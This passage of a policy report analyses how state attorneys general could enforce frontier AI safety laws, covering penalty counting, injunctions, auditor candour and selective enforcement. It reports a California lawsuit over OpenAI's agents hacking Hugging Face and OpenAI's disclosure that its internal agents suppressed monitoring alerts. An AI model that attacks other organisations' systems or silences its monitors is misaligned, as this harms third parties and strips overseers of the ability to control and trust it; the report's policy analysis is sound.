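The maximum penalty in Illinois and New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In California, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, including for repeat violations. The total depends on how a court counts violations, which the laws do not specify.

| How a court might count | Maximum in California | Maximum in Illinois or New York |
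|---|---|---|
| **One violation for the release** | $1 million | $1 million |
| **One for the release, one for a false claim that all twenty exercises were run** | $2 million | $4 million |
| **One for each of the five missing exercises** | $5 million | $13 million |

The higher figures for Illinois and New York apply only if a "subsequent" violation can be part of the same case as the first. The company would argue that the word means a violation committed after a court has penalised an earlier one.

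An attorney general might also want to count each day the model stayed on sale as a separate violation, but the clause in California's SB 53 does not mention days. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, part of another California AI law, does count each day separately, with a penalty of $5,000 a day. A developer would cite the difference as evidence that legislators did not intend daily penalties in SB 53.

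The $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the large-developer threshold of $500 million. The share is far smaller for the leading developers. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If so, the penalty is about 0.004% of that, or roughly 23 minutes of revenue. Running five more exercises would probably cost less than the penalty, but delaying a major release to run them could cost much more.

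General consumer law sets smaller penalties per violation, but they can add up to larger totals. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations penalized at that rate would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for about 240,000 misleading marketing communications about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 each. A developer that repeated a false safety claim in thousands of customer contracts would face a similar calculation, but a developer that skipped a test and said nothing to customers probably would not.

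The destination of the penalties also varies. Illinois puts penalties under SB 315 into a special state fund that receives settlements and penalties from the attorney general's consumer-protection and corporate cases, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). If such a fund helps pay for the office's work, a company it sues may argue that the office sued to raise money. A legislature could avoid this argument by sending the penalties to the state's general budget.

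### Injunctions and publicity

An injunction could hurt a developer much more than a penalty. A judge might forbid the company to release another frontier model until it had given the state all twenty test logs. A month's delay to a flagship product would matter even to a company that could easily pay a $3 million penalty.

The penalty clauses of the three frontier laws do not mention injunctions, so an attorney general would have to seek one under another statute. California's Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another law as unfair competition, so the attorney general could probably use it to seek an injunction over a breach of SB 53. New York's Executive Law would require repeated or persistent illegality, and in Illinois the attorney general would probably need to show that the company had deceived consumers.

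Publicity can reach a company's business customers, insurers and recruits before a court rules. For a large developer, losing one government or bank contract might hurt more than the penalty. But the damage depends partly on how dramatic the story is, and a skipped test that seriously affects safety may get less attention than a strange but harmless chatbot conversation. An office that announces an accusation and later drops it cannot easily repair the harm, so it should publish the result of a closed audit as prominently as it announced the start.

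### Enforcement up to December 2026

No attorney general appears to have brought a case under a frontier AI law by December 2026. Only California's framework duty was in force by then.

The closest case is California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The cover page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled customers about its monitoring and secure test environments. These allegations could also support a framework case.

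The older laws let the state seek an injunction and avoid the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation and an order requiring monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These remedies would go well beyond a $1 million penalty, but the state still has to prove its allegations.

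Other states have also relied on older laws. The Legal 500 reported in late November that a few had filed or were considering cases over AI agents that entered other organisations' websites. Because these cases rely on older laws, the courts have not yet decided how precise a promise in a framework must be before breaking it leads to a penalty, or how to count violations.

### Candour with an auditor who can sue

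Developers have reason to tell a prosecutor less than they would tell an invited evaluator. OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence of this. It gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions. But according to the complaint, it answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the office.

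The comparison is imperfect because METR's investigation had a narrow, agreed scope, while the attorney general wanted information about many more incidents. The account of the subpoena response also comes from the side that is suing. But a careful company lawyer would advise treating the two inquiries differently in just this way.

The state is also using OpenAI's published admissions against it. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide to publish less as a result.

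Supporters of state audits can answer that a company may ignore an auditor who has no enforcement power. OpenAI at first declined METR's request for broader data, and METR could not compel the company to provide it. In the hacking example, the company could ignore an invited evaluator's recommendation to run the five missing exercises, but the attorney general could demand the logs and sue.

Each argument applies best to a different kind of information. The state can often use records and testimony to establish whether a promised test took place, even if the company is unhelpful. It depends much more on the company's candour to learn about near misses and half-understood problems that no auditor would know to ask about. Aviation has a separate channel for these. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The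 FAA generally does not use the reports to punish anyone, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. It still investigates and penalises violations it discovers in other ways.

A state could let developers report near misses on similar terms, with exceptions for deliberate concealment and serious harm. The three frontier laws do not provide for this, so an attorney general could offer only a policy of leniency, which a successor might withdraw.

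#### Separating auditors from litigators

The audit team could have its own manager and files within the attorney general's office. The litigators would not choose the tests or attend the interviews. The auditors would refer a matter to the litigators only if they found a material deviation, a false statement or obstruction, and would send a written account of the finding with the supporting records. After a referral, the litigators would use their own legal demands to gather further evidence, so that nobody could accuse the auditors of using friendly interviews to build a lawsuit.

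The office should tell the company at the start about this arrangement and that findings may lead to a case. In *United States v. Tweel* (1977), a tax agent let a taxpayer's accountant believe that an audit was an ordinary civil one, although the Justice Department's organised crime section had requested it. A federal appeals court threw out the records the agent obtained. That was a criminal case, and a civil court might be less strict, but a company would use the same argument to attack the state's evidence.

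An internal barrier between auditors and litigators will only partly reassure a developer, because both teams work for the same elected official. In an office of ten, the litigators may also need the auditors' engineers to explain the evidence. A more convincing arrangement would put the auditors in another agency, such as New York's Department of Financial Services, and let that agency refer violations to the attorney general. However, an agency that values its relationship with developers might refer few violations. A legislature could require it to refer every material deviation within, say, 30 days.

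### Selective enforcement

Suing a well-known AI company brings an elected attorney general attention. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI as saying that California's case "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The California Department of Justice had said earlier that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face gives the state an ordinary reason to start with OpenAI, but the choice would look more even-handed if the office could show that it had asked other developers the same questions.

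The way an office announces a case can strengthen this kind of complaint. The California Attorney General's Office titled its press release for the lawsuit *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which reads more like a campaign slogan than a description of a legal claim. In his statement, Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, a claim the court has yet to consider.

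Political pressure can also make an office too lenient. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general might hesitate to threaten companies that bring in so much money, and a lenient decision would be harder to notice than a lawsuit.

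Courts offer limited protection against selective enforcement. A company alleging it must usually show that the state spared others in a similar position and chose the company for an improper reason, such as its political views. Being the first company the state sued is not enough. Judges can narrow an excessive demand, dismiss a weak case or refuse an unfair settlement, but they have few opportunities to intervene when an attorney general quietly leaves a favoured company alone.

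Written selection criteria would deal with both problems better, if the office adopted them before it knew which companies they would affect. The office could give companies points for a credible employee report, a major release, a removed promise and the time since their last audit. It would then audit the companies with the highest scores and some others chosen at random. It could publish the criteria but keep the random draw secret until the audits began. A senior official who departed from the ranking would have to record the reason. Another inexpensive safeguard is to send the same question to every large developer when one has a problem. After finding the five missing exercises, for example, the office could ask all five developers for the test logs from their latest release.

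The office should also report each year how many audits it opened at each company, what prompted them, how long they took and how they ended, including those that found nothing. Existing reporting duties don't cover this. California's attorney general has to publish figures on employee reports. In Illinois and New York, another agency writes the annual report, which mainly covers safety incidents. A legislature could add the audit figures and have the state auditor check a sample of closed files, because a file the office closed to protect a company would otherwise look the same as one it closed for lack of evidence.
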